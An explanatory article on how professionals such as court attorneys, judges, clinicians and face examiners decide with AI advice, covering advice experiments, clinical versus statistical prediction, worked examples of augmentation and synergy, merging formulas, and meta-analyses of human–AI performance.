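# Human–AI collaboration in professional judgement

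## The basic set-up of professional judgement with AI advice

Human–AI collaboration in professional judgement means that a trained person decides a case after seeing an AI system's output. For example, a judge sees a risk score before setting bail, a doctor sees a suggested diagnosis, and a lawyer starts from an AI-generated draft. Psychologists, economists, computer scientists and legal scholars have studied whether this improves the person's decisions, and their answers vary a good deal with the task, the tool and the person.

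In debt cases, the Superior Court of Los Angeles County handles as many as 30,000 requests a year for default judgment, which is judgment against a defendant who has not answered the claim. Staff attorneys have about four minutes to check each file against more than a dozen requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) describes software that marks each requirement "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" and cites the passages in the file that it relies on. It has so far been tried only with law students. In a recent debt purchase, for example, a company might allege a certain date of last payment. The attorney must decide whether the evidence in a sworn declaration supports that date and whether the company sued within four years of it. If the software shows "Satisfied", she can accept that or check the exhibits herself.

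Her decision is a professional judgement, meaning a decision on a particular case by someone who is trained to make it and accountable for it, where no rule settles the answer. California's statute sets the list of requirements, but it does not settle whether this account statement is good enough evidence of that payment. The software is an AI adviser, a system that gives a recommendation, score or draft to a person who makes the final decision. The term covers both a large language model that works through case files and a points score that a clerk could add up on paper. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, found that most risk scores in criminal justice still rest on older statistical methods of the second sort.

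### Advice, merging and splitting

Professionals who have a formula often say that they use both the formula and their own judgement. Grove and Meehl (1996) argue in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that this doesn't resolve cases where the two disagree, since a dental school cannot both admit and reject the same applicant. Professionals therefore need a procedure for deciding which answer to follow, and three are in use.

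When an AI system gives advice, a person sees its output, chooses how much weight to give it, and makes the decision. She can use private information, meaning facts about the case she has that the system lacks, and she remains accountable for the result. The drawback is that nobody else controls how much weight she gives the output, and nobody knows in advance how much it will be.

In statistical merging, a fixed formula weighs the two judgements instead of the professional. Person and machine each judge the case without seeing the other's answer, and the formula combines the results. If a psychiatrist puts the chance of reoffending at 40 per cent and a risk tool puts it at 20, an equal-weight average gives 30. If past cases show that the tool forecasts better, the formula can give it more weight. Grove and Meehl note that a formula can also use a clinician's impressions. They cite a 1941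 study by Wittman of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia, which combined 30 ratings in a scale, some of them as impressionistic as whether a patient had an anal or an oral character. Among the 56 patients who went into remission, the scale was right about 90 per cent of the time and the psychiatrists' own conference about 52 per cent. The psychiatrists made inferences of this kind every day, but they combined them less accurately than the scale did.

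When cases are split, a deferral rule sends some to the machine and others to a person. A court might let software alone confirm that a file contains a signed declaration, and leave its attorneys the harder question of who owned the debt after each resale. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2024 bail study by Ashesh Rambachan, who simulated handing decisions to an algorithm only where judges made systematic mistakes. That division did better than the judges alone. The results of handing every decision to the algorithm depended on the assumed policy aims of bail.

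### The advice experiment

Much of what researchers know about advice comes from one experimental design, the judge–advisor system, in which the "judge" is whoever makes the decision. Psychologists first used it with human advisers, on tasks such as guessing the year the Suez Canal opened or a stranger's weight from a photograph. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024) traces how researchers later extended it to AI.

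The participant reads a case and records a first judgement, often with a confidence rating. The experimenter then shows the advice, and the participant gives a final judgement. Last, the experimenter compares the first judgement, the advice and the final judgement with the ground truth, the correct answer for that case. If an attorney first marks a payment date "Not Satisfied" and switches to "Satisfied" after seeing that advice, the switch corrects her judgement if the evidence supports the date and otherwise introduces an error. Details vary between studies. In *Algorithm, expert, or both?* (2025), for example, participants answered yes or no and saw advice only when it contradicted their first decision.

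When the answer is a number, the experimenter can also measure how far the person moved towards the advice. Someone who starts at 20 per cent, sees advice of 40 per cent and settles on 30 per cent has moved half the distance, which is a "weight of advice" of 0.5. The general practitioners in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (2022) averaged 0.54, but in 29 per cent of responses they ignored the algorithm altogether.

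In the concurrent version, the advice is on the screen from the start, as it is for the Los Angeles attorney. This is closer to office practice, but the experimenter never learns what each participant would have decided unaided, and has to compare her with other people who worked without the software. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which used the two-step form. The review also found that 20 of the experiments used lay participants, often on tasks outside their expertise, so the results should be applied to courts and hospitals with caution.

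Either version requires comparing the results of the person alone, the AI alone, and the two together. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024) build their method for evaluating AI advice around these three results in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* Suppose attorneys alone get 80 per cent of files right, attorneys with the software 85, and the software alone 90. A trial that left out the software's own result would look like a success. With all three, the court learns that its attorneys improved by five points, but also that their corrections to the software introduced more errors than they fixed.

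Ground truth can be the hardest part to obtain. For the debt files, three trained law students labelled every case independently, and the majority answer was treated as correct. Ground truth is harder to obtain for bail, because a court can observe whether a released defendant comes back for trial, but no one can know what a jailed defendant would have done.

### Accuracy and its parts

Accuracy is the share of decisions that match the ground truth. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 debt cases in which the Los Angeles court had granted default judgment and found that 4 per cent had defects serious enough to rule out such a judgment. At that rate, 40 of 1,000 files would have such defects. Hypothetical software flags the 1,000 files as follows.

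| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective files | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Sound files | 96 | 864 | 960 |

The software is right on 30 + 864 = 894 files, an accuracy of 89.4 per cent. The 96 sound files that it flags are false positives, one in ten of all sound files. The 10 defective files that it lets through are false negatives, a quarter of all defective files. A false positive delays a creditor with a good claim, while a false negative can lead to the garnishment of a debtor's wages for a debt that nobody properly proved.

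The base rate is the share of cases that have the feature being looked for, here 40 in 1,000, or 4 per cent. A clerk who approved every file unread would be right 96 per cent of the time, more often than the software, but would catch no defects. A low base rate also makes most alarms false. Of the 126 flagged files, only 30, about 24 per cent, are defective.

Many tools produce a probability, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which it counts as a warning. A court that flags files at a 20 per cent chance of a defect will catch more defects than one that flags them at 50 per cent, but it will also delay more sound claims. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat this as a choice about values, which data cannot determine. To compare tools without fixing a threshold, researchers use the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the tool ranks a randomly chosen positive case above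 a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. An attorney who says she is 90 per cent sure, for example, should be right nine times in ten. Similarly, if a tool gives 200 defendants a 10 per cent risk of reoffending and about 20 of them reoffend, it is well calibrated for that group. If 60 do, the tool may still rank defendants in the right order, but a judge who takes the 10 per cent at face value will underestimate the risk. Very few validation studies of criminal risk tools report calibration, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi.

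### Clinical and statistical prediction

Researchers compared experts with formulas before computers existed. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 parolees in Illinois. He took 21 facts about each parolee, such as the offence, age and previous record, and counted how many were favourable. Recht recounts in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) that one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable facts offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Prison psychiatrists with access to the same facts also made predictions. According to Grove and Meehl, they were slightly better than the count at predicting success on parole and much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided.

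In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 studies that compared "clinical" prediction, in which an expert combines the information in his head, with "statistical" prediction, in which a formula or table combines it. The formula matched or beat the expert in every study, counting as a tie one that Meehl had mistakenly scored as a win for the clinicians. This was true even when the experts had extra information. In a 1943 study by Sarbin, for example, college counsellors predicted new students' grades using an interview, a personality inventory and an eight-page form. An equation with only two variables, school grades and an aptitude score, predicted about as well as the counsellors for women and better for men.

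Later reviews reached the same conclusion. Grove and Meehl report that, of 136 studies, 64 favoured the formula, 8 favoured the expert and 64 found the two roughly equal. They counted a study as favouring one side if the gap was about as large as that between 60 and 50 per cent correct. The full analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), put the average advantage of formulas at about 10 per cent. It found a substantial advantage in 33 to 47 per cent of studies, depending on the method of analysis, so the count of 64 in 136 is at the top of that range. The most direct evidence for criminal justice comes from *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025), which pooled 31 studies with 45,673 risk judgements. The tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending better than unstructured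 judgement did, even after the team allowed for weak study designs.

Recht argues that the way Meehl posed the question makes the result almost inevitable. Meehl asked about cases with a few possible outcomes and machine-readable data, and judged predictions by their average performance over many cases. If a group of cases has identical recorded data *x*, and the outcome occurs in a share *q* of them, then predicting *p* for every case gives an average squared error of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* = *q*. For example, if 30 of 100 parolees with the same recorded data reoffend, a forecast of 30 per cent for each of them gives an average error of 0.21, and a forecast of 50 per cent gives 0.25. A formula built on past rates will come close to the best prediction as long as the future resembles the past.

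An expert can improve on the formula only with information outside *x*. Meehl's example was a professor who goes to the cinema on 90 per cent of Fridays but has just broken his leg. Meehl granted that clinicians notice such things, but he wanted someone to count how often they are right when they claim to have noticed one. Recht points out that statistical rules lose accuracy as populations change, and that Meehl himself thought clinical expertise indispensable for open-ended questions. Much legal work is open-ended, such as drafting the reasons for a decision.

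### Three separate questions

Research in Meehl's tradition compares how well formulas and experts predict. It leaves open what happens when the expert sees the formula's output and makes the final decision. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, writing about risk assessment in criminal courts, therefore distinguish between whether the tool predicts the outcome, whether it predicts better than people, and whether people decide better with it.

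In their notation, a tool bases its prediction on recorded facts *X*, such as age and criminal history. A judge also uses *X*, along with unrecorded facts *U*, such as signs of remorse or a gang tattoo, but is subject to noise *ε*, such as the effects of fatigue. A tool that predicts far better than chance can therefore still be less accurate than a judge if *U* is informative enough, or much more accurate if *ε* outweighs the benefit of *U*. A court cannot tell which is the case from evidence that the tool works.

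AI advice won't necessarily help a professional even if the AI is more accurate than she is. Suppose an attorney working alone is right on 80 of 100 debt files and the software is right on 90. Both are right on 70, only the attorney on 10, and only the software on 20, so they disagree on 30. If she always keeps her own answer, she gets 80 right, and if she always accepts the software's, she gets 90. If she picks the right side in every disagreement, she gets 100, and if she picks the wrong side every time, she gets 70, which is worse than either alone. Their separate scores don't determine how many she will get right within that range. The same reasoning applies when the software is the less accurate of the two, so a tool that performs worse than professionals might still help them.

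Dyevre and Shahvaroughi borrow a comparison with drug trials from Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), in which early trials establish basic safety, middle ones compare the drug with a placebo or current practice, and late ones measure its effect on patients. The Public Safety Assessment, a nine-factor score for pretrial decisions in the United States, has been through all three stages. A review of six pretrial tools, including this one, found AUC values between 0.64 and 0.73, so the tools are predictive but far from perfect. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that replacing the judge's decisions with the score's recommendations made classification worse, with more cash bail for people who would not have reoffended. This need not contradict the pooled results of Viljoen and colleagues, because a score can rank defendants well while the threshold for recommending cash bail is too low. In the late-stage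 test, a randomised trial, judges who received the recommendations followed them about 70 per cent of the time, and their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who decided without them.

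## When a person and a machine together can beat the better of the two

That trial showed no sign of augmentation, in which a person with an AI system performs better than the person alone. Synergy is a higher standard, in which the person and the AI together perform better than either does alone. The earlier example, in which attorneys scored 80, the software 90 and the two together 85, showed augmentation, but synergy would have required a score above 90. Complementarity refers to the differences in knowledge or errors between person and machine that make synergy possible. Some researchers also use the word to mean synergy itself.

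A person can do better with a machine than alone (augmentation) without the pair beating the better of the two (synergy). In an Italian study, 12 radiologists judged MRI scans of injured knees, then saw the output of a simulated AI system and made a final decision. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, report that the radiologists were right 76 per cent of the time at first and 77 per cent after seeing the output, while the system alone was right 80 per cent of the time. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* notes that many studies find augmentation mainly because the AI was more accurate than the participants, who could improve by always following it.

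### A worked example

Suppose again that an attorney working alone is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases and the software is right on 90. This time there are four cases that both get wrong.

| | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney right | 74 | 6 |
| Attorney wrong | 16 | 4 |

If the attorney keeps her answer whenever the software agrees with it, she gets the 74 right and the 4 wrong. Her result then depends on the 22 disagreements. Let *a* be the share of the 16 cases in which she accepts the software's right answer, and *r* the share of the 6 cases in which she rejects its wrong answer. Together they get 74 + 16*a* + 6*r* cases right. This is more than 90 only if

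6*r* > 16(1 − *a*), or equivalently *r* > 16(1 − *a*)/6.

The left side of the first inequality is the number of software errors she corrects, and the right side is the number of right answers she rejects. If she accepts 90 per cent of the right answers, she has to reject about 27 per cent of the wrong ones. If she accepts 70 per cent, she has to reject 80 per cent of the wrong ones. If she accepts only 60 per cent, she can't beat the software even by catching every error. She can reach at most 96, by settling every disagreement correctly.

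Augmentation, in which the pair beats the person alone, is much easier than beating the better of the two. An attorney who accepts 70 per cent of the software's right answers and rejects half of its wrong ones can expect to get about 88 cases right, eight more than she gets alone and two fewer than the software.

She also doesn't know which kind of disagreement she is facing. If she accepts the software's answer at the same rate *k* whether it is right or wrong, for example by tossing a coin, then *a* = *k* and *r* = 1 − *k*, and the total is 80 + 10*k*, which never exceeds 90. To achieve synergy, she has to accept right answers more often than wrong ones, but the difference can be modest. If she accepts 90 per cent of the right answers, she can accept almost three-quarters of the wrong ones and still beat the software.

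### Different information and different errors

One reason a person and a machine can do better together is that they have different information. An attorney may remember that a creditor has filed doubtful records in other cases, while the software uses only the current file. But the software may find a date on page 60 that she has no time to look for.

Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, found synergy in a classroom experiment with 69 participants, who decided how much of a product to order in each period of a simulated business. A standard formula recommended orders from past demand. A large language model could adjust the formula's recommendation using product descriptions and dates, for example to allow for swimwear selling in summer. On a normalised profit scale, participants who saw only the formula's recommendation scored 0.466, and the language model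 alone scored 0.482. Participants who saw the language model's recommendation and reasoning scored 0.534.

The average could come from a mixture of weak participants who followed the AI and strong ones who ignored it, with nobody beating both their own solo result and the AI's. Baek and colleagues could not check this directly, because no participant played the same product both with and without the language model, so they compared the spread of scores in the two groups. Suppose that 60 per cent of people with the AI score above a certain mark, only 20 per cent of people without it do, and the AI alone falls below the mark. At least 40 per cent of people must then have done better with the AI than either they or the AI would have done alone. Using this kind of bound, Baek and colleagues estimated that at least 30 to 60 per cent of participants gained in this way, depending on the product.

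Part of the gain came from participants who noticed that an order had gone missing when the language model did not. Both had the delivery record, so they differed in how well they used the same information, which is the other source of complementarity.

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues compared how 145 people and five image-recognition networks sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and oven. For some photographs, all six people who judged the image were right and highly confident, while at most one of the five networks was right. For others, at least four networks were right and at most one person was.

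People and machines also make different types of error when matching faces. *A Comparison of Human and Machine Learning Errors in Face Recognition* (Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo, 2025) reports a test on 543 pairs of photographs that two face recognition models had already judged, including every pair that either model got wrong. Three online participants judged each pair without seeing the models' answers, and the researchers averaged their responses. Participants wrongly matched fewer than 5 per cent of the 216 pairs that showed different people. At least one model had wrongly matched 126 of those pairs, so the participants must have rejected at least about nine in ten of the models' false matches.

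People were less help with missed matches. They wrongly judged about 30 per cent of the same-person pairs to show different people, and these errors were concentrated in pairs that the models also got wrong. Human review therefore has the most to offer in catching false matches, which can lead police to arrest the wrong person. This applies to people who judge the photographs independently, and operators who see the machine's match before deciding may do worse.

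### Why shared errors lower the ceiling

When person and machine are both wrong about a case, choosing between their answers cannot produce the right one. The ceiling in the worked example is therefore 100 minus the number of shared errors. In the table below, the attorney stays at 80 and the software at 90, and only the overlap between their errors changes. A correlation of 0 means the errors are independent, so both are wrong on 20 per cent of 10 per cent of cases, or 2 in 100.

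| Both wrong | Only attorney right | Only software right | Correlation of errors | Ceiling | Wrong answers she must reject if she accepts 90% of right ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 | −0.17 | 100 | over 20% |
| 2 | 8 | 18 | 0 | 98 | over 23% |
| 4 | 6 | 16 | 0.17 | 96 | over 27% |
| 8 | 2 | 12 | 0.50 | 92 | over 60% |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.67 | 90 | impossible |

In the last row, the attorney is wrong whenever the software is wrong, so she cannot improve on its accuracy, even though she is still right 80 per cent of the time.

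Different models can make many of the same errors. The two face recognition models made 231 and 269 errors on 5,460 pairs, and 137 of those errors were on the same pairs, compared with about 11 expected if their errors had been independent. Their developers had trained both on the same collection of celebrity photographs, which may be part of the reason. A second model of this kind is a poor check on the first. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues found that people also had more trouble with pairs that both models got wrong than with pairs that only one got wrong.

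Steyvers and colleagues estimated how strongly the underlying confidence of different judges was correlated, which is related to the correlation between their errors but not identical. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and between 0.65 and 0.75 for two networks. A person and a network therefore provided more independent evidence than two people or two networks did.

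### Merging judgements by formula

With statistical merging, the attorney would no longer settle disagreements with the software. Even an equal-weight average gives some weight to confidence. If the attorney puts the chance that a file meets a requirement at 55 per cent and the software puts it at 10, the average is 32.5 per cent, so the software's more confident judgement decides the outcome.

Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018), in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, tested averaging algorithms' scores with the ratings of 57 forensic facial examiners from five continents, whose conclusions can support testimony in court. The examiners had three months to compare 20 pairs of photographs with their usual tools. They rated each pair from +3 (strong support that it showed the same person) to −3 (strong support that it showed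 different people). Four algorithms developed between 2015 and 2017 scored the same pairs for similarity. The researchers converted these scores, which the examiners never saw, to the examiners' scale and averaged them with each examiner's ratings.

The median examiner had an AUC of 0.93 and the best algorithm 0.96. When the researchers combined each examiner's judgments with that algorithm's, the median rose to 1.0, a perfect ranking. Pairs of examiners did less well, and groups without a machine needed four examiners to reach the same median. Combining an examiner's judgments with those of the weakest algorithm, whose AUC of 0.68 was no better than the median student's, brought no improvement.

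The test had only 20 pairs, chosen for their difficulty. Ranking them perfectly does not mean error-free casework, which also depends on the threshold for declaring a match. The algorithms are now old, so the study is weak evidence of how today's software compares with examiners. Its findings about individual variation are still relevant to courts. David White, a co-author who worked at the Australian university UNSW, said that accuracy ranged from about 50 to 100 per cent, which is a problem because courts commonly hear from just one examiner (UNSW, 2018).

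A follow-up helps to explain why the weakest algorithm added nothing. In *Unlocking the power of partnership*, Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025) averaged the ratings of 73 people, from students to professional examiners, with those of a single algorithm. Each person had 30 seconds for each of 84 pairs. Averaging helped most when person and machine were about equally accurate, and the benefit fell steadily as the gap widened, disappearing at about 0.092 in AUC. The algorithm scored 0.947, so people who scored above about 0.855 could still improve on it, while most people below that made the result worse.

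The researchers then averaged only when the gap was small enough and otherwise used the algorithm alone, which gave a mean AUC of 0.969. They chose the cut-off using the same data, so it may not carry over to other tasks. To apply such a rule, a laboratory would also need to test each examiner's accuracy.

### Steyvers's Bayesian model

A plain average gives a weak judge as much weight as a strong one. The Bayesian model of Steyvers and colleagues instead estimates how much weight to give each judgement. It assumes that the person and the machine each have a hidden score for every possible label of an image, and that this score tends to be higher for the right label. The machine reports a probability for every label, while the person reports one label with low, medium or high confidence. The model uses images with known answers to estimate how well the person's and the machine's scores pick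 out the right label, how reported confidence relates to those scores, and how strongly the two sets of scores are correlated. It then calculates the most probable label for each new image.

In a simplified form, let *h* be the strength of the person's signal, *m* the strength of the machine's, and *ρ* the correlation between them. The accuracy of the merged pair rises with

*R*² = (*h*² + *m*² − 2*ρhm*) / (1 − *ρ*²).

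When the two signals are equally strong, this becomes 2*h*²/(1 + *ρ*). If each signal has a strength of 1, one judge alone has a value of 1. A person and a machine whose signals correlate at 0.4 reach 1.43, while two people or two machines whose signals correlate at 0.7 reach only 1.18.

The researchers used a stricter test than synergy, requiring the mixed pair to beat both a pair of people and a pair of machines, since an organisation could add a second person or a second machine instead. With the same correlations and a machine signal of 1, the mixed pair beats two machines only if the person's signal is at least about 0.79. Steyvers and colleagues likewise found that the mixed pair won only when the difference in accuracy between the person and the machine fell within a fairly narrow range. Within that range, adding a machine less accurate than the person could help more than adding another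 person.

An ideal formula can achieve ordinary synergy more easily. The difference between *R*² and the machine's own *m*² is (*h* − *ρm*)²/(1 − *ρ*²), which is never negative. With correct estimates, the formula gives a weak judge little weight, and including that judge does not reduce its accuracy. In practice, the estimates come from a limited number of past cases and can be wrong.

Mixed pairs were more accurate when the model used both sides' confidence and corrected for the labels each tended to confuse. Compared with using neither, this raised accuracy from 89.5 to 93.3 per cent for the least distorted images and from 63.6 to 74.8 per cent for the most distorted. Asking people how sure they were helped about as much as correcting for their typical confusions, and an office could easily add this step.

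### The "no free lunch" theorem

Many organisations have no record of how their staff and their software judged the same past cases. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that, without such a record, well-calibrated probabilities alone cannot guarantee a good result.

1. Each case has a yes-or-no answer, and the score is the share of cases decided correctly.
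2. Each judge, human or machine, gives a calibrated probability. A judge working alone answers "yes" above 50 per cent and "no" below it.
3. The merging rule uses only these probabilities and always gives the same answer for the same set of them.
4. The rule has to work however the judges' predictions happen to be related.

In this theorem, a rule is reliable if it is never less accurate than the least accurate judge. This is a low standard, yet the theorem shows that a reliable rule must essentially follow the same judge every time. The only real exception is when another judge is completely certain. Averaging, majority voting and following the most confident judge will therefore sometimes do worse than every judge involved.

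An example with the same structure as their proof shows how this can happen. An attorney and her software each estimate the chance that a file meets a requirement.

| Files | Requirement met? | Attorney | Software | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Yes | 75% | 100% | 87.5% |
| 30 | Yes | 100% | 75% | 87.5% |
| 5 | Yes | 100% | 33% | 67% |
| 5 | Yes | 33% | 100% | 67% |
| 10 | No | 75% | 33% | 54% |
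| 10 | No | 33% | 75% | 54% |
| 10 | No | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The attorney and the machine are both calibrated. For example, the attorney gives 40 files a 75 per cent chance of meeting the requirement, and 30 of them do. Alone, each gets 85 files right. Averaging their probabilities gets only 80 right, because the average is just above 50 per cent for 20 files that fail the requirement.

The attorney's 75 per cent is accurate across all the files to which she gives that figure, but not for those to which the software gives 33, because none of them meets the requirement. A court with records of past files could find this pattern and answer "no" whenever the two figures are 75 and 33. It would then get all 100 files right.

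One way around the theorem is to use records of how the judges' predictions relate to each other and to the outcomes, as Steyvers's model does. Another is to rely on the judges being independent. Under Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, a majority of independent voters who are each more likely to be right than wrong is more accurate than any one of them. But Peng and colleagues note that nobody can generally guarantee such independence between a person and an AI. The exception for certainty also suggests a division of labour in which one side decides and the other corrects only obvious errors. Being 95 per cent sure is not enough for the guarantee, because that figure may be wrong for the cases in which the two disagree.

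The theorem concerns what can be guaranteed, not how often merging fails in practice, so it is consistent with the gains from averaging judgements about faces. It also depends on how the results are scored. If the score is the squared error of the probability, averaging never does worse than the worst judge. The paper leaves open whether the result extends to questions with more than two possible answers.

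### Formal conditions for synergy when a person decides

A professional who receives advice can also look at the case itself, so she can use more than two probabilities. Campagner and colleagues therefore allow the final decision to depend on anything about the situation, and they describe two conditions that the results must meet for synergy to occur.

- **Human correction:** when the final decision follows the person against the AI, the AI is wrong more often than right.
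- **Algorithmic correction:** when the final decision follows the AI against the person, the person is wrong more often than right.

If the person never changes an answer on which she and the AI agree, synergy occurs exactly when human correction and algorithmic correction both hold. In the 100-case example, human correction means that 6*r* > 16(1 − *a*), and algorithmic correction means that 16*a* > 6(1 − *r*), which is also the condition for augmentation. When the AI is more accurate than the person, human correction implies algorithmic correction, so human correction is enough for synergy.

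People sometimes change an answer that they and the AI agreed on. A doctor who looks at an X-ray again may find a fracture that both she and the AI had missed, which can take the pair above the ceiling in the worked example. She may also abandon an answer that both had right. In the general version of the theorem, the net gain from each kind of correction has to exceed the net loss from such changes. These conditions are exact because they rearrange the definition of synergy. Researchers can use them to locate a failure after a trial, but not to predict one from the accuracy of the person and the AI.

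The researchers applied them to seven two-step advice experiments with clinicians, including the knee study. The last two columns of the table, calculated from their counts, correspond to *a* and *r*.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | Accepted AI's right answer when own was wrong | Kept own right answer when AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 16% | 91% |
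| Heart recordings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 86% |
| Gastrointestinal bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% | 85% |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 34% | 85% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 34% | 78% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 64% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 81% | 90% |

Synergy occurred in the last three tasks, where clinicians working alone were more accurate than the AI. The largest gain, on spinal X-rays, is the least certain because it comes from only seven orthopaedists and 12 images. In the other four tasks, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and their corrections did not improve on its accuracy.

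Campagner and colleagues attribute those failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Their own counts suggest instead that the clinicians fell short of the AI because they rejected most of its right answers when their own were wrong. They still resisted the AI's errors, keeping at least 85 per cent of their right answers in all four tasks when it was wrong.

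## What experiments show about joint performance

In those seven experiments, clinicians beat the AI only where they had been more accurate to begin with. Meta-analyses, which pool many experiments, show whether this pattern holds more widely.

### Measuring the effect

Experiments measure performance in different units, such as right answers, minutes or essay marks. To pool the results, researchers convert each one into Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, with a small correction for small samples. Suppose attorneys get 80 of 100 files right on average without software and 85 with it, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 10. The difference is half a standard deviation, so *g* is about 0.5, which psychologists conventionally call a medium effect. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average attorney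 with the software does better than about 69 per cent of attorneys without it.

A five-file gain would give a *g* of 1 if the standard deviation were 5. A large *g* can therefore come from a small practical gain among people whose performance varies little.

### The average results

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only experiments that reported results for the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, caution that most of these experiments used simple classifiers that predate today's language models.

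The same team has since built an automated successor that covers only generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports the results of the successor's October 2026 run. The table gives 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Compared with the person alone (augmentation) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74), from 370 effects | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61), from 1,955 effects |
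| Compared with the better of the two (synergy) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07), from 370 effects | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18), from 171 effects |

The two analyses share almost no studies, so the second is close to an independent replication. But its synergy figure comes from only 54 experiments, because fewer than one in ten of the effects came with a result for the AI alone. Those experiments may differ from the rest in other ways. The two synergy intervals overlap a good deal, so the figures don't show that human–AI pairs do worse with generative AI than with older systems.

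Reviews limited to medicine report similar results. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found that clinicians using a language model did not consistently outperform the model alone. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises a meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies by Liu and colleagues, who found that AI generally helped clinicians, but that clinicians working with AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected.

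### Why results differ between experiments

In the 2026 analysis, about 93 per cent of the variation between results reflected real differences between experiments, and the rest was due to chance. A court therefore can't assume that its result will be near the average. Both analyses looked for moderators, which are features of an experiment associated with better or worse results.

In Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis, the strongest moderator of joint performance was whether the person or the AI was better alone. On average, the pair beat both when the person was better (*g* = 0.46) but fell short of the AI when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). The researchers illustrate this with experiments that used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In classifying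 birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

The figures don't establish this, because part of the contrast follows from the definitions. When the person is better than the AI, augmentation and synergy are the same comparison, so any improvement on her own score counts as synergy. When the AI is better, she has to improve by more than the gap between them to achieve synergy. People improved more on their own performance when the AI was stronger (*g* = 0.74), and the 2026 analysis showed the same tendency. The hotel participants improved by 14 points and the bird participants by 9, yet only the bird participants achieved synergy.

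In the 2024 meta-analysis, results also depended on the type of task. Human–AI pairs did worse than the better partner alone when they chose between fixed options (*g* = −0.27), but not when they created something such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19). The second figure comes from only 34 effects and is not reliably different from zero, so it gives only slight reason to expect more from joint work on a draft judgment than on a yes-or-no ruling.

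Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned the person and the AI separate parts of a task in advance, too few to draw a conclusion. With more such experiments in 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues found that dividing the labour was associated with better performance relative to both the person alone (augmentation) and the better of the person or the AI alone (synergy). Explanations from the AI were also associated with larger gains over the person alone, although they had made no significant difference in 2024.

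These findings are suggestions for further experiments. The researchers tested each feature separately and did not correct for the number of tests, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The features also overlap, so if the experiments that divided the labour also tended to recruit professionals, for example, the analysis could not tell which of the two had helped. The 2024 analysis did not consider outcome feedback, but a later re-analysis did.

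### How far to trust an automated meta-analysis

Agents built on OpenAI's language models did nearly all the work for the 2026 analysis. They collected 15,495 records, kept 2,403 after reading the abstracts and 420 after reading the papers, and extracted the data. If an agent misreads an experiment's design at one stage, the error carries into the next stage.

Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage, and had an agent built on a different company's model, Anthropic's Claude, do the same. The agent agreed with 90 per cent of the decisions on abstracts and 83 per cent of those on full papers, where the disagreements arose because it could not access the text. It found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in 30 papers, but that result is compatible with errors in nearly one paper in ten. Vaccaro and colleagues also acknowledge that models from different companies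 may make the same mistakes, in which case agreement between them is weak evidence that they are right.

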